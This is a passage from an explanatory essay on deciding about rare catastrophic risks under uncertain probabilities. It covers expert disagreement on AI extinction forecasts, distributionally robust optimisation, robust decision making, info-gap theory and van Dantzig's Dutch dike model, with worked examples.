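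Past accuracy has not settled which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 2022 participants on 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025 and found the experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall. Even if one group had done better, three years of good forecasts would be limited evidence that its forecasts for the rest of the century are accurate.

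AI researchers also disagree among themselves. In a December 2024 survey cited in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of them put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more.

Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not rely on such numbers, because no validated model or method produced them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies, in effect, that a decision-maker who cannot avoid choosing must use rough expert judgements, since doing nothing is also a choice. Both points are reasonable, and how much the disagreement matters depends on the price of the safeguard. Both groups in the 2023 study should want a measure that would prevent the catastrophe entirely if it cost less than 0.12% of the loss, and neither should want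 it if it cost more than 20%. Between those prices they would disagree, and another round of forecasting would probably not change that.

It may be more productive to ask how the catastrophe would happen. Breakthrough Journal recommends examining the pathways to disaster and the assumptions behind precise-looking probabilities. It discusses a 2025 RAND study that concluded AI could not cause human extinction through nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads. This limit on the loss does not depend on anyone's forecast. As the journal points out, it is not very reassuring, since such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people or more.

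Finding a pathway can also lead to a repair. Suppose the operator's engineers traced the pessimistic account to a specific fault and fixed it, so that p was 0.01% whichever account had been right. The expected yearly loss would fall from $20.8m to $1m, so the repair would be worth up to $19.8m a year. Perfect information about p was worth $12m when the original safeguard was the only option. Someone who gave the pessimistic account a 5% chance would still value the repair at about $5m a year, although the engineers' imperfect study of p was worth nothing to them.

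## What does a distributionally robust decision gain and lose by using less data?

The operator's engineers may never trace the pessimistic account to a fault, and its experts may never agree on how likely that account is. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) lets the operator decide anyway, by choosing the action with the lowest expected cost under the worst distribution in its ambiguity set:

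minₐ max_F E_F[C(a, ξ)]

Here ξ is the uncertain quantity, C(a, ξ) is the cost of action a, and F is any distribution in the set.

If the set of possible distributions contains only one, a distributionally robust decision is the same as one based on a full probabilistic model. If the set contains every distribution over a range of outcomes, the decision is the same as in robust optimisation, because the worst distribution puts all its weight on the worst outcome. The choice of set therefore determines how cautious the decision is.

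Kuhn and colleagues connect DRO to the Ellsberg paradox, a thought experiment about two urns. One has 50 red and 50 blue balls, and the other has an unknown mix. Many people prefer to bet on the urn with known odds, even if the other might offer better odds. That preference explains why DRO appeals to people, but it doesn't show that a dike planner should share it.

### Known mean and variance

Scarf's 1958 set contains every distribution with a given mean and variance. Within it, the probability of an outcome at least k standard deviations above the mean can be as high as:

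1 / (1 + k²)

If only the mean and standard deviation are known, the probability of an outcome at least ten standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/101. A normal curve would give such an outcome a probability of about one in 10²³. The distribution that reaches the limit has a 1/101 chance of an outcome ten standard deviations above the mean, and otherwise gives an outcome a tenth of a standard deviation below it.

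The surges in the earlier dike example have almost exactly this shape, contrived as it may look. Their mean is 3 m and their standard deviation is about 0.6 m, so the 8.94 m surge that comes in one year out of 100 is about ten standard deviations above the mean. A planner who fitted a normal curve with the correct mean and variance would dismiss that surge as impossible, while one who used Scarf's set would allow for it.

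The same set also contains distributions in which the sea overtops a 4 m dike in 26% of years, whereas the true figure is 1%. The planner would need a dike about 22 m high to reduce the worst-case chance of overtopping to 0.1%, although no surge exceeds 8.94 m.

In practice the planner has to estimate the mean and variance. Delage and Ye (2010) enlarged the set to allow for errors in both estimates. As Delage and colleagues summarise the guarantee, the chosen action will, with a stated confidence, do at least as well on average as the DRO calculation predicts, provided the observations are independent and the allowances are large enough. The allowances shrink as data accumulate, and quadrupling the number of observations roughly halves the allowance for the variance.

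This does not help a planner whose record contains no extreme surges. Fifty identical readings of 2.94 m have zero variance, and Delage and Ye's allowances are multiples of the estimated variance, so the set contains only one distribution, a surge of 2.94 m every year. The chance of getting such a record is 61%, so no 95% guarantee can hold with 50 years of data. By the rule of three, such a guarantee needs at least about 300 years.

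Even unlimited data would not remove all of the excess caution. Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can share the same mean and variance, so knowing both exactly does not identify the true distribution, and the planner's figure would stay at 26%.

### Distance from a nominal model

A planner who has a model but does not fully trust it can treat it as a nominal distribution and include every distribution close to it. **Relative entropy**, also called Kullback-Leibler divergence, is a common measure of closeness. For a facility that either fails or does not fail in a given year, the relative entropy of a worst-case probability q relative to a nominal probability p₀ is:

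D(q, p₀) = q ln(q/p₀) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p₀))

The ambiguity set contains every q for which D is at most a chosen radius. Suppose the operator uses its engineers' main account, in which p is 0.01%, as the nominal model.

| Radius | Highest p in the set | Most the operator would pay for the safeguard per year | Choice at $20m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | $0.8m | Do not buy |
| 0.001 | 0.08% | $6.5m | Do not buy |
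| 0.0057 | 0.25% | $20m | Either |
| 0.01 | 0.38% | $30m | Buy |
| 0.036 | 1% | $80m | Buy |

The decision changes at a radius of about 0.0057. An operator that picks a larger radius has in effect judged that p might be above 0.25%, so the choice of radius takes the place of the tail estimate it hoped to avoid making.

The radius is also harder to judge than a probability, because its meaning depends on what the set is drawn around. If the operator drew the set around its average of 0.208%, the decision would flip at a radius of only 0.00004. If it instead drew the set around the 80% and 20% weights on its two accounts of the facility, the decision would flip at about 0.0054. An operator should therefore convert any proposed radius into the highest p it allows, and ask the engineers whether that p is believable.

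The order of the two distributions also matters. The table uses the usual order, measuring the worst case relative to the nominal model. If the operator reversed the order, a radius of 0.01 would allow a p of about 1.05%, and the decision would flip at a radius of about 0.0021.

The radius can sometimes be set from data. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) gives a standard rule for this, based on the chi-squared distribution. For relative entropy with two possible outcomes and 95% confidence, the radius is about 1.92 divided by the number of observations, so it would fall below 0.0057 after about 340 years. But the rule is an approximation for large samples, and it uses the same record to estimate the nominal distribution. A facility with a p of 0.01% has only a 3% chance of failing at least once in 340 years. If it does not fail, the nominal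 p is zero and D is infinite for every q above zero, so the set contains only p = 0, however large the radius.

A nominal model that leaves out a failure path has the same defect. At any radius, every distribution in the usual ambiguity set gives zero probability to events that have zero probability under the nominal model.

### Distance measured in the outcomes themselves

**Wasserstein distance** avoids this problem. It treats probability like a pile of sand and measures how far the sand must move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. Moving 1% of the probability by 6 m gives a distance of 0.06 m. A set defined by this distance can therefore include distributions that give some probability to outcomes that have never occurred, as long as this doesn't require moving too much probability too far.

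Suppose the radius is 0.01 and every observation lies at least 2 units from the region where failure occurs. Then at most 0.01/2, or 0.5%, of the worst distribution's probability can lie in that region. If the region were at least 4 units away, the limit would be 0.25%.

The dike planner has 50 readings of 2.94 m, and the true distribution is 0.06 m from that record, so 0.06 m is the smallest radius that includes it. A 4 m dike is 1.06 m above the readings, so its worst-case chance of overtopping with that radius is 0.06/1.06, or 5.7%. For a 9 m dike, the chance is about 1%.

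Even a much smaller radius would change what the planner builds. Raising the dike from 4 m to 9 m is worth its cost of $30m a year under the worst distribution once the radius exceeds about 4 mm. Few planners could say whether the record is 3 mm or 5 mm from the true distribution by this measure, and the operator would have the same trouble defending a relative entropy of 0.0057.

According to Kuhn and colleagues, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2018) proved that if the radius shrinks at a suitable rate as data accumulate, the worst-case cost converges from above to the lowest cost achievable under the true distribution. The excess caution therefore fades, which does not happen with a set based on mean and variance. The result cannot cover the heaviest tails, those with a tail index of 1 or less. For these, the average loss is infinite, so the true distribution is infinitely far from any finite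 record and no radius would include it.

Wasserstein distance also requires a scale, such as surge height, that measures how close each year came to disaster. If a log records only whether the facility failed, the operator would have to invent the distance between a year with a failure and a year without one.

### The sense in which DRO is optimal

Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) asked in *From Data to Decisions* how best to estimate expected cost from a record of past costs. They were concerned with disappointment, which happens when an action's true expected cost is higher than the estimate. In one of their examples, a planner who averages past costs is disappointed about half the time, even with a very large sample.

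They considered every estimate that depends only on how often each outcome has occurred and changes smoothly with those frequencies. Among these, they looked for ones whose chance of disappointment falls at least as fast as e^(−rn) after n observations, whatever the true distribution is. The worst-case expected cost over a relative entropy set of radius r is one such estimate, and no other is lower for any record. Anyone who reports a lower figure for even one possible record must accept a chance of disappointment that falls more slowly for some true distribution.

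The proof assumes independent observations and a finite list of possible outcomes. It also takes r as given, so the operator cannot use the theorem to decide how cautious to be. "Optimal" here describes only the estimate of cost. If p is 0.01%, an operator that buys the safeguard because of a DRO calculation still overpays by $19.2m a year.

For tail risks, the most useful part of the result may be that the optimal set measures the record relative to the worst case, the reverse of the usual order. Van Parys and colleagues explain that the usual set ignores outcomes absent from the data, even though an outcome with positive probability may not appear in a short record. If the record contains no failures, the reversed set allows any p up to 1 − e^(−r). If the operator sets r at 3/n, this limit is almost exactly the rule of three.

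They also prove a guarantee for finite samples. With d possible outcomes, the chance of disappointment is at most:

(n + 1)ᵈ e^(−rn)

The formula holds for every action and every true distribution, but it is loose. Under the formula, a facility would need about 8,400 years without a failure to bring the worst-case p below 0.25% and the bound on disappointment down to 5%, compared with 1,200 years under the rule of three.

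### Methods made for extremes

Relative entropy works poorly far out in the tail because the worst case depends only weakly on the nominal probability. With a radius of 0.01, a nominal p of 0.01% allows a p as high as 0.38%. If the engineers cut their nominal figure to one in a billion, which is 100,000 times smaller, the set would still allow 0.08%, a reduction by a factor of less than five.

This can be serious when losses have no upper limit, as Blanchet and Murthy (2016) show in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, a draft of an article later published with Fei He. They draw the set around a model fitted by extreme value theory. One problem that motivates their work is estimating, from 200 years of data, the wind speed that New York exceeds once in 1,000 years. A relative entropy set around most common models, however small its radius, contains distributions with an infinite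 mean or variance. The worst-case expected loss can then be infinite, so it can't be used to compare safeguards.

They recommend replacing relative entropy with **Rényi divergence**, a family of measures with an order α. Relative entropy is the case α = 1, and a higher order penalises large increases in small probabilities more heavily. If the nominal model has tail index k, the worst-case tail has the index:

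k × (α − 1) / α

An order of 2 turns an index of 3 into 1.5, which means a much heavier tail but still a finite mean. The radius does not appear in this formula, so it affects how likely extreme losses are but not how quickly they become rarer as they get larger. Blanchet and Murthy suggest choosing the order α to match the uncertainty about the index. If the estimated index is 3 but it could plausibly be as low as 2, the matching order is 3.

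Their formula for worst-case probabilities can also be applied to the facility.

| Nominal p | Highest p with relative entropy, radius 0.01 | Highest p with Rényi divergence of order 2, radius 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.38% | 0.11% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.08% | 0.0003% |

With Rényi divergence of order 2 and a radius of 0.01, the operator would not buy the $20m safeguard. It would buy only if the radius were raised to about 0.056. The operator therefore has to justify both the choice of divergence and the radius, because changing either one can change the decision.

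A distributionally robust decision also still needs a nominal tail. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) finds the same relation between the two indices for Rényi divergence, and shows more generally that the worst-case tail for such divergences depends on the nominal tail. If an analyst starts with an index that is far too high, much of that error will carry into the worst case.

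Lam and Mottet (2017) use no nominal tail. They assume only that the probability density is convex beyond some threshold, so that it falls steeply at first and then levels off, as in all the standard models. They then search for the worst tail that fits the data up to the threshold.

Ordinary extrapolation can underestimate tail risks, so it is not a safe alternative to these methods. *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation* (2023) reports a test using data from a gamma distribution, which has a light tail, and an event with a true probability of 0.5%. The upper bounds from standard curve-fitting covered the true probability between 65% and 91% of the time, depending on where in the tail the event lay. In the worst case, the average upper bound was 0.46%, below the true probability. Blanchet and Murthy also give an example in which standard extrapolation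 severely underestimates an extreme value and their robust procedure covers it.

### Whether the caution is excessive

The usual complaint about DRO is that it protects against distributions nobody believes in. The table shows how much that can cost in the dike example. It gives the most that planners using different methods would pay each year to raise the dike from 4 m to 9 m, if each flood costs $10bn.

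| Method | Most the planner would pay per year |
|---|---|
| Mean-value decision | $0 |
| Relative entropy around the 50 readings, in the usual order, any radius | $0 |
| Full distribution | $100m |
| Wasserstein distance, radius 6 cm | $470m |
| Relative entropy in the reversed order, radius 3/50, with an 8.94 m surge listed as possible | $580m |
| Known mean and variance | $2.5bn |
| Robust optimisation, with surges of up to 8.94 m possible | $10bn |

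The three DRO methods that detect the danger would justify paying about five to 25 times what the protection is worth. But the planner cannot know the $100m figure without the full distribution, and two of the cheaper methods would leave the dike as it is. All the cautious methods lead to the right decision at the $30m price used earlier, but they would lead to the wrong one if raising the dike cost $300m.

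Defenders of DRO reply that the planner can shrink the set by using what it knows about the distribution's shape. The next table shows how much difference this makes for an outcome at least ten standard deviations above the mean.

| Assumption in addition to the mean and variance | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 101 |
| The distribution has a single peak | 1 in 227 |
| The tails are bounded by those of a normal curve with the same variance (sub-Gaussian) | About 1 in 10²¹ to 10²² |
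| The distribution is exactly normal | About 1 in 10²³ |

Assuming that the distribution has a single peak reduces the limit by a little more than half. The assumption about the tail nearly eliminates the risk, but a planner who could defend that assumption would have had little need for DRO.

Even a mild shape constraint can exclude the true distribution. The distribution of surges at the dike has two peaks, at 2.94 m and 8.94 m, as it might if a rare kind of storm caused the large surges. A planner who assumed a single peak would conclude that a surge of 8.94 m has a probability of at most 0.44%, less than half the true probability. Before adding such a constraint, the planner should ask whether extreme surges have the same cause as ordinary ones.

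A physical limit on the outcome is often easier to defend. If the planner could show that no surge can exceed 9 m, a 9 m dike would be safe under every distribution in the set, and a 22 m dike would be unnecessary.

The other way to shrink the set is to collect more data or combine several sources. Combining several kinds of set makes the worst distribution difficult to find, because the search covers an infinite range of possibilities under several complicated constraints at once. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) develops approximations for these problems, including ones that combine Wasserstein, divergence and moment sets. Sets can also describe an unknown dependence, such as that between two layers of safeguards.

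More records from one dike or one facility shrink the ambiguity set slowly, for the same reasons that p is hard to estimate. DRO needs less data than a full model mainly because it lets the planner act before tail events appear in the record.

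## What can be decided when nobody agrees on the probabilities?

DRO requires agreement on which probability distributions are possible, and sometimes people can't agree even on that. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not. In his terms, a roulette bet is a risk, while the chance that a new technology fails in a way nobody has seen before is an uncertainty. Deep uncertainty also includes disagreements about things other than probabilities. Lempert and Turner (2020), in *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, point out that the parties may even disagree about what problem they are trying to solve, whereas most quantitative tools compare choices under a single description of it.

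### Rules that use no probabilities

Several simple rules choose an action from its results in a list of possible futures, without any estimate of how likely each future is:

- Wald's rule picks the action with the best worst case.
- Savage's rule, **minimax regret**, picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest.
- Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of each action's best and worst cases, with the weights set by the decision-maker's optimism.
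- Laplace's rule gives every listed future the same weight.

The table shows the most the operator would pay each year for its safeguard under three of these rules and under its original weights.

| Rule | If p is 0.01% or 1% | If p could also be 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wald's rule | $80m | $800m |
| Minimax regret | $40.4m | $400.4m |
| Laplace's rule | $40.4m | $293.6m |
| Weights of 80% and 20%, with 1% moved from the lowest value to the new one | $16.6m | $24.6m |

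An operator can follow minimax regret or Hurwicz's rule without stating a probability, but its choices still imply one. Minimax regret is less extreme than Wald's rule because it also counts the cost of needless protection. With only two values of p, it gives the same limit as Laplace's rule, so an operator that follows it acts as if the two accounts were equally likely. Under Hurwicz's rule, the operator would buy the $20m safeguard unless it put more than 75.8% of the weight on the best case. This is equivalent to giving the 1% figure less than a 24.2% chance of being right, which is the break-even chance from the original calculation.

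Critics also object that whoever names the most extreme future controls the result. Under minimax regret, adding an account that puts the risk at 10% raises the maximum worth paying for a safeguard about tenfold, even if everyone finds that account far-fetched. An operator that gives the new account a 1% chance raises the most it would spend by only about half. Leaving out far-fetched futures would help, but deciding which ones are far-fetched requires a judgement about probability, unless something like a physical limit rules them out.

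Minimising regret favours caution when too little protection would do more harm than too much, so it does not always mean preparing for the most extreme future. When analysts applied it to models of climate and the economy, it favoured deeper emission cuts than maximising the expected outcome did, because a weak policy could have much worse consequences than a strong one.

### Robust decision making

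**Robust Decision Making (RDM)** grew out of a dispute at RAND over combat simulations. When a British task force sailed for the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations were for insight and not for prediction. RDM uses such models to find out how a plan could fail. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, presented it as a way to plan for the long term with modern computers. An analysis has five steps:

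1. The parties list their options, the uncertain quantities, their measures of success and the models that connect them.
2. Analysts run each option through a large number of plausible futures.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which each option fails, often with an algorithm that looks for short descriptions such as "high demand and slow repairs".
4. The parties compare the options, and work out how likely the bad conditions would have to be to change their choice.
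5. They revise the options or add new ones, and repeat the tests.

RDM lets the parties try to agree on an action while keeping their own assumptions, whereas an analyst who maximises expected utility needs agreement on the assumptions first. For the operator, the third step would show that going without the safeguard costs more than buying it whenever p is above 0.25%. Someone who puts p at 0.5% and someone who puts it at 5% could then agree to buy it.

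Robalino and Lempert used an early version of the method in 2000 to compare four climate policies: no action, a carbon tax, a subsidy for low-emission technologies, and the tax and subsidy together. Their model of how energy technologies spread had 30 uncertain inputs. They used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 futures that differed as much as possible but all fitted the history of 1950 to 2000. Projected emissions for the middle of this century still varied by up to a factor of ten.

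The tax alone and the combination consistently beat the other two policies. The tax alone did best when climate damage was small and new technologies spread easily, and the combination did best otherwise. The tax alone had large regrets where it lost, but the combination's were fairly small. A chart plotted the probability of high climate damage against the probability of obstacles to new technology, with a line marking where the best policy changed. Two people with different probabilities could be on the same side of the line, and so have the same best policy.

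RDM can require as much modelling as a full probabilistic analysis. Running four policies through 1,611 futures takes 6,444 simulations, and testing every combination of two values for each of 30 inputs would take more than a billion. Many studies can run on a laptop, but some recent ones needed computing clusters or cloud services. The parties don't have to agree on probabilities, but somebody must still build a simulation they accept as plausible.

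### Adaptive plans

The fifth step often produces an **adaptive plan**, which sets out what to do now and what would later trigger a change. RAND developed a related method, assumption-based planning, to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War. Planners identify the assumptions that would make the plan fail if they were wrong. They then choose **signposts**, which are events or trends that would reveal a failing assumption, and decide in advance how to respond.

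Suppose a facility with a p of 1% also develops a minor fault in one year out of five, while one with a p of 0.01% never does. The operator will run its facility for 20 years and can start or stop renting the $20m safeguard at the end of each year. The table gives the total regret of four plans, ignoring what the operator would learn from a major failure.

| Plan | Regret if p is 0.01% | Expected regret if p is 1% |
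|---|---|---|
| Never rent | $0 | $1,200m |
| Always rent | $384m | $0 |
| Start renting when a minor fault appears | $0 | $297m |
| Rent for five years, stop if no minor fault has appeared, and restart if one appears later | $96m | $95m |

The last plan cuts the worst regret to a quarter of what it would be if the operator always rented. It relies on one probability, the rate of minor faults, but these happen every five years, so maintenance records can provide much better evidence about them than about p.

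*Adaptive mitigation strategies* (2021) finds a similar benefit in a climate-economy model. When planners adjusted emission cuts to observed temperatures, high regrets fell sharply. They avoided overspending if the climate was less sensitive to emissions and excessive warming if it was more sensitive.

An adaptive plan helps only if the signpost appears early enough for the operator to act before a major failure. If the failure itself is the first sign that p is 1%, the operator has already lost $10bn.

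### Comparing the rules on a lake

A lake that absorbs too much phosphorus can suddenly turn cloudy and stay that way. Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, used a simple model of such a lake to compare expected utility, the precautionary principle and three versions of robust decision making. (The precautionary principle says, roughly, that people should avoid a serious harm without waiting for proof of it.) A town benefits from activities that pollute the lake, but nobody knows at what concentration the lake will turn. ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a course exercise that rebuilds the model, gives the concentration X from one year to the next as:

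next year's X = 0.2X + natural inflow + the town's pollution (+ 0.25 if X has reached the threshold)

The natural inflow averages 0.1 and X starts at 0.125. The town's best evidence puts the threshold near 0.8, but it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. If the town trusts that evidence completely, its best strategy starts with pollution of 0.31 a year. If the threshold is really 0.3, the lake passes it after one year of average inflow:

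0.2 × 0.125 + 0.1 + 0.31 = 0.435

Even if the town then stopped polluting altogether, X would settle at about 0.44, so the lake would stay cloudy and the town would have no time to learn from its mistake.

The exercise compares this strategy with a cautious one that starts at 0.01 and keeps a larger safety margin. The figures below are the total benefit to the town over 100 years, with later years counting for less.

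| True threshold | Strategy that trusts the evidence | Cautious strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15.2 | 7.3 |
| 0.3 | −310.8 | −17.4 |

If these were the only possible thresholds, the town would have to think 0.9 about 37 times as likely as 0.3 before the bolder strategy was worth choosing. These numbers are illustrative, because the exercise's author had to guess the details of the cautious strategy from a chart and could not fully reproduce the original results.

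Lempert and Collins found that no single approach was always best. Maximising expected utility is best by definition if the town's probabilities are right. Robust strategies may be preferable when the uncertainty is deep enough and the town has enough options. Options matter because a town with only a bold strategy and a very cautious one has to accept a large loss in one case or the other, while an intermediate strategy may do fairly well in both. The three versions of robustness were trading some expected performance for less sensitivity to assumptions, doing acceptably across many futures, and keeping options open. They led to similar strategies, which Lempert and Collins regard as a way to keep the spirit of the precautionary principle while fixing some of its faults.

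Other studies of the lake also found problems with maximising expected utility. According to *The Lake Problem*, a reading list, Peterson, Carpenter and Brock showed in 2003 that people who maximise expected utility can make the lake collapse periodically if they are uncertain about the threshold. *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem* found that the strategy with the highest expected utility performed far worse under deep uncertainty.

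The lake example favours caution, however. In the version above, a cloudy year causes a loss of 10, while a year of pollution at the initial level brings a benefit of 0.31, so one cloudy year cancels 32 years of benefits. A robust strategy is less useful where mistakes do less harm or are easier to reverse.

### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim's **info-gap theory** starts from a best estimate and asks how wrong it could be before a plan became unacceptable. The robustness of an action a is:

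robustness(a) = the largest α for which C(a, u) ≤ c for every u within α of û

Here û is the estimate of the uncertain quantity u, C is the cost, and c is the highest acceptable cost. A planner chooses c and then prefers the action with the greatest robustness.

Suppose the operator estimates p at 0.01% and will accept an expected cost of up to $30m a year. It can tolerate a p of up to 0.5% with the $20m safeguard but only 0.3% without it, so it buys the safeguard. If it will accept only $22m, it can tolerate a p of up to 0.1% with the safeguard and 0.22% without it, so it does not buy. It buys the safeguard only if its cost limit is above $25m. The operator doesn't need a probability distribution for p, but it does need a reason for the cost limit it chooses.

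*Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) compared info-gap with RDM on paths for greenhouse gas emissions. In its model, a major Atlantic ocean current could collapse if carbon dioxide passed an unknown threshold. The model was similar to one developed to compare decision rules in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012). The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations, and the study did not declare either one better. They differ in the order of their analyses, in how they treat gains and losses, and in how they use imprecise probabilities.

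Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician and persistent critic of info-gap, argues that the theory is unsuited to the severe uncertainty it is meant for. His *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) points out that the theory makes no claim about which values of u are likely. It therefore gives no reason to think the true value is more likely to be near the estimate than far from it, yet it measures robustness by searching outwards from the estimate and stopping at the first failure.

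This can mislead, as an invented example shows. Engineers must choose a mount for a machine that will vibrate at an unknown frequency between 0 and 100 hertz, which they estimate at 20. Mount A holds only between 10 and 30 hertz, and mount B holds everywhere except between 25 and 26. A has a robustness of 10 and B of only 5, so A ranks higher under info-gap, although B works across 99% of the range. B would rank higher in an RDM analysis that tested the whole range. The objection does not affect the operator's choice above, because a higher p always means a higher cost, so there is no safe region beyond the first failure.

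Some users of info-gap have tried to answer the objection. Hall and Harvey (2009) assumed values become less likely as they move away from the estimate, and Hine and Hall (2010) assumed the true value lies in a cluster around it. Sniedovich replies that neither assumption appears in Ben-Haim's books. Both are also claims about likelihood, though much weaker than a full probability distribution. If the engineers had good reason to expect a frequency near 20 hertz, mount A could be the right choice.

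Sniedovich also criticised a 2011 draft of the comparison by Hall and colleagues. The draft covered only four strategies and 2,662 combinations of uncertain values, so the researchers could have tested every strategy on every combination instead of searching outwards from an estimate. Hall and colleagues wrote in the draft that neither method strictly ranks the options and that both are meant to inform judgement. Sniedovich responded by citing passages in which Ben-Haim tells readers to choose the most robust option.

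### Whether probabilities can be avoided

RDM tests the whole range, but analysts have to decide how to sample it. RDM studies often use Starr's domain criterion, which favours the option that does best, or does acceptably, in the largest number of futures. This gives more weight to the parts of the range that are sampled more densely. The table shows the share of futures in which each of the operator's choices is acceptable, for two sets of futures with p between 0.01% and 1%. The values of p are evenly spaced in the first set and evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale in the second, with as many between 0.01% and 0.1% as between 0.1% and 1%.

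| Highest acceptable regret per year | Even spacing: buy | Even spacing: do not buy | Logarithmic spacing: buy | Logarithmic spacing: do not buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 76% | 24% | 30% | 70% |
| $10m | 88% | 37% | 45% | 79% |
| $20m | 100% | 49% | 100% | 85% |

With a limit of $0 or $10m, the better choice depends entirely on the spacing. With a limit of $20m, the spacing doesn't matter because buying is acceptable in every future. Philosophers have asked whether robust methods seem sensible only because people implicitly assume that doing well in many futures makes success likely. That is clearly true for the first two rows, but a choice that is acceptable everywhere in the range doesn't depend on that assumption.

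The same dispute came up in an online discussion about using these methods for AI governance and other global risks. A critic argued that anyone can assign equal probabilities when they have no better information. In his example, an action could gain 1,000, gain 500 or lose 500, with unknown probabilities, and doing nothing leads to zero. With equal weights the action is worth 333 on average, so he would take it. He also thought that people who refuse to give a number often confuse the best current estimate with other matters, such as whether more research is worthwhile or whether the audience will think the number is more certain than it is.

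Defenders of the methods replied that a cautious person might still do nothing, and that conflicting evidence is different from having no evidence. They also said that the result of using equal weights depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. This can change the operator's decision. If the operator lists the pessimistic account and three versions of the optimistic one, equal weights give the 1% figure a 25% chance and the operator buys the $20m safeguard. Adding a fourth optimistic version lowers that chance to 20%, and the operator does not buy.

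One defender said that analysts usually sample uncertain quantities uniformly, and the critic replied that this was basically what he had been suggesting. He was right about cases where analysts count or average the sampled futures. But if they use the sample only to find where a plan fails, it must cover the range well but need not reflect anyone's beliefs. They can then report that the safeguard is worthwhile when p is above 0.25% and let readers judge whether p is that high.

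That judgement is still about probability, but it is easier than estimating p. It does not settle the decision when the parties' estimates lie on opposite sides of 0.25%. They then need better evidence or a new option both can accept, such as a cheaper safeguard.

One published outline for applying these methods to AI governance proposes simulating governments, AI companies, civil society groups and users as separate agents, then testing policies on tens of thousands of scenarios. Its author calls the models rough and preliminary, and gives no results. Analysts would not have to agree on the probability of a catastrophe, but they would need rules for how each group behaves, how AI capabilities develop and how safeguards fail. A rival project takes the approach the critic preferred. It is meant to turn a map of hypotheses about AI into a model that calculates the probability of particular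 catastrophes from experts' estimates, which users can replace with their own.

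## Did full risk models pay in flood defence, nuclear power and spaceflight?

On 1 February 1953, a North Sea storm broke Dutch dikes in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. That October, the engineers planning new defences asked the mathematician David van Dantzig how high a dike should be, and he had a provisional answer by December. Dutch flood policy has drawn on his model ever since. The histories of Dutch flood defence, nuclear power and the Space Shuttle give some evidence of how much effort full probabilistic models take, what they change, and whether a simpler rule would have worked as well.

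### A dike model built in two months

Dutch engineers had traditionally built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. This rule needs no model, but it gives cities and pastures the same protection, and how much it gives depends on the length of the record. If every year is alike and independent of the others, the chance that next year's highest flood will exceed those of the previous n years is 1/(n + 1). Reliable Dutch data began in 1888, so a dike that met this rule just before the 1953 flood had about a 1 in 66 chance of being overtopped each year.

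Van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, looked instead for the height at which construction and expected flood damage together cost the least. He relied on a 1939 finding by the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder that the chance of the sea exceeding a given level falls exponentially as the level rises. In the simplest version of the model, and leaving out the fixed cost of starting work, raising a dike by X metres leads to:

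total cost = kX + p₀V e^(−αX) / r

Here k is the cost per metre, p₀ is the yearly chance of a flood at the dike's present height, V is the damage from a flood, and α measures how quickly floods become rarer with height. Dividing by r, the interest rate minus the rate of economic growth, adds up the losses of all future years. The cheapest heightening is:

X = (1/α) ln(αp₀V / rk)

Van Dantzig knew most of these constants only roughly and thought nobody could improve the estimates within a reasonable time, so he used the worst realistic value of each, which amounts to a robust decision. His values were 2.6 per metre for α, 0.38% for p₀, 2% for r, 42m guilders for k and 20bn guilders for V. With these, the simple formula gives a heightening of 2.1 m. His fuller version, which allowed for land and dikes sinking by up to a metre a century, gave a dike height of 6.73 m, compared with the existing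 4.25 m. He considered that combination of assumptions too pessimistic and judged about 6 m to be safe enough.

The formula also shows how much precision was worth paying for. Flood damage appears inside a logarithm, so doubling V raises the best height by only 27 cm. If the planner's figure for V is m times the true one, the regret is:

regret = (k/α)(ln m + 1/m − 1)

| Planner's figure for flood damage | Resulting error in height | Regret |
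|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 89 cm too high | 23m guilders |
| Twice too high | 27 cm too high | 3m guilders |
| Half the true figure | 27 cm too low | 5m guilders |
| A tenth of the true figure | 89 cm too low | 108m guilders |

A twofold error in the damage estimate hardly matters compared with the 88m guilders that the heightening costs. A tenfold error does matter, and is much worse if the estimate is too low. The same table applies to errors in p₀, because the formula multiplies p₀ by the damage. A planner could therefore use rough figures for both and round them up.

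Van Dantzig needed this tolerance for rough figures because V had to include human lives. He doubled the material damage to cover deaths and the disruption a flood would cause, and called the choice of factor more or less arbitrary. Applied to the losses of 1953, this factor implied roughly 0.8m to 1.1m guilders per death. He wrote that the responsible authorities should choose the factor, since neither mathematics nor economics could determine it.

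Errors in α are more serious, because α determines how much each extra metre of dike reduces the chance of a flood. The highest recorded floods lay off Wemelsfelder's line, which suggested that a different type of storm had caused them, as with the two kinds of surge in the earlier example of a 4 m dike. When van Dantzig's colleagues analysed one such group of storms separately, the extra height needed to halve the chance of a flood rose from 21 cm to 25 cm, so an extra metre of dike would make floods 16 times rarer instead of 27 times.

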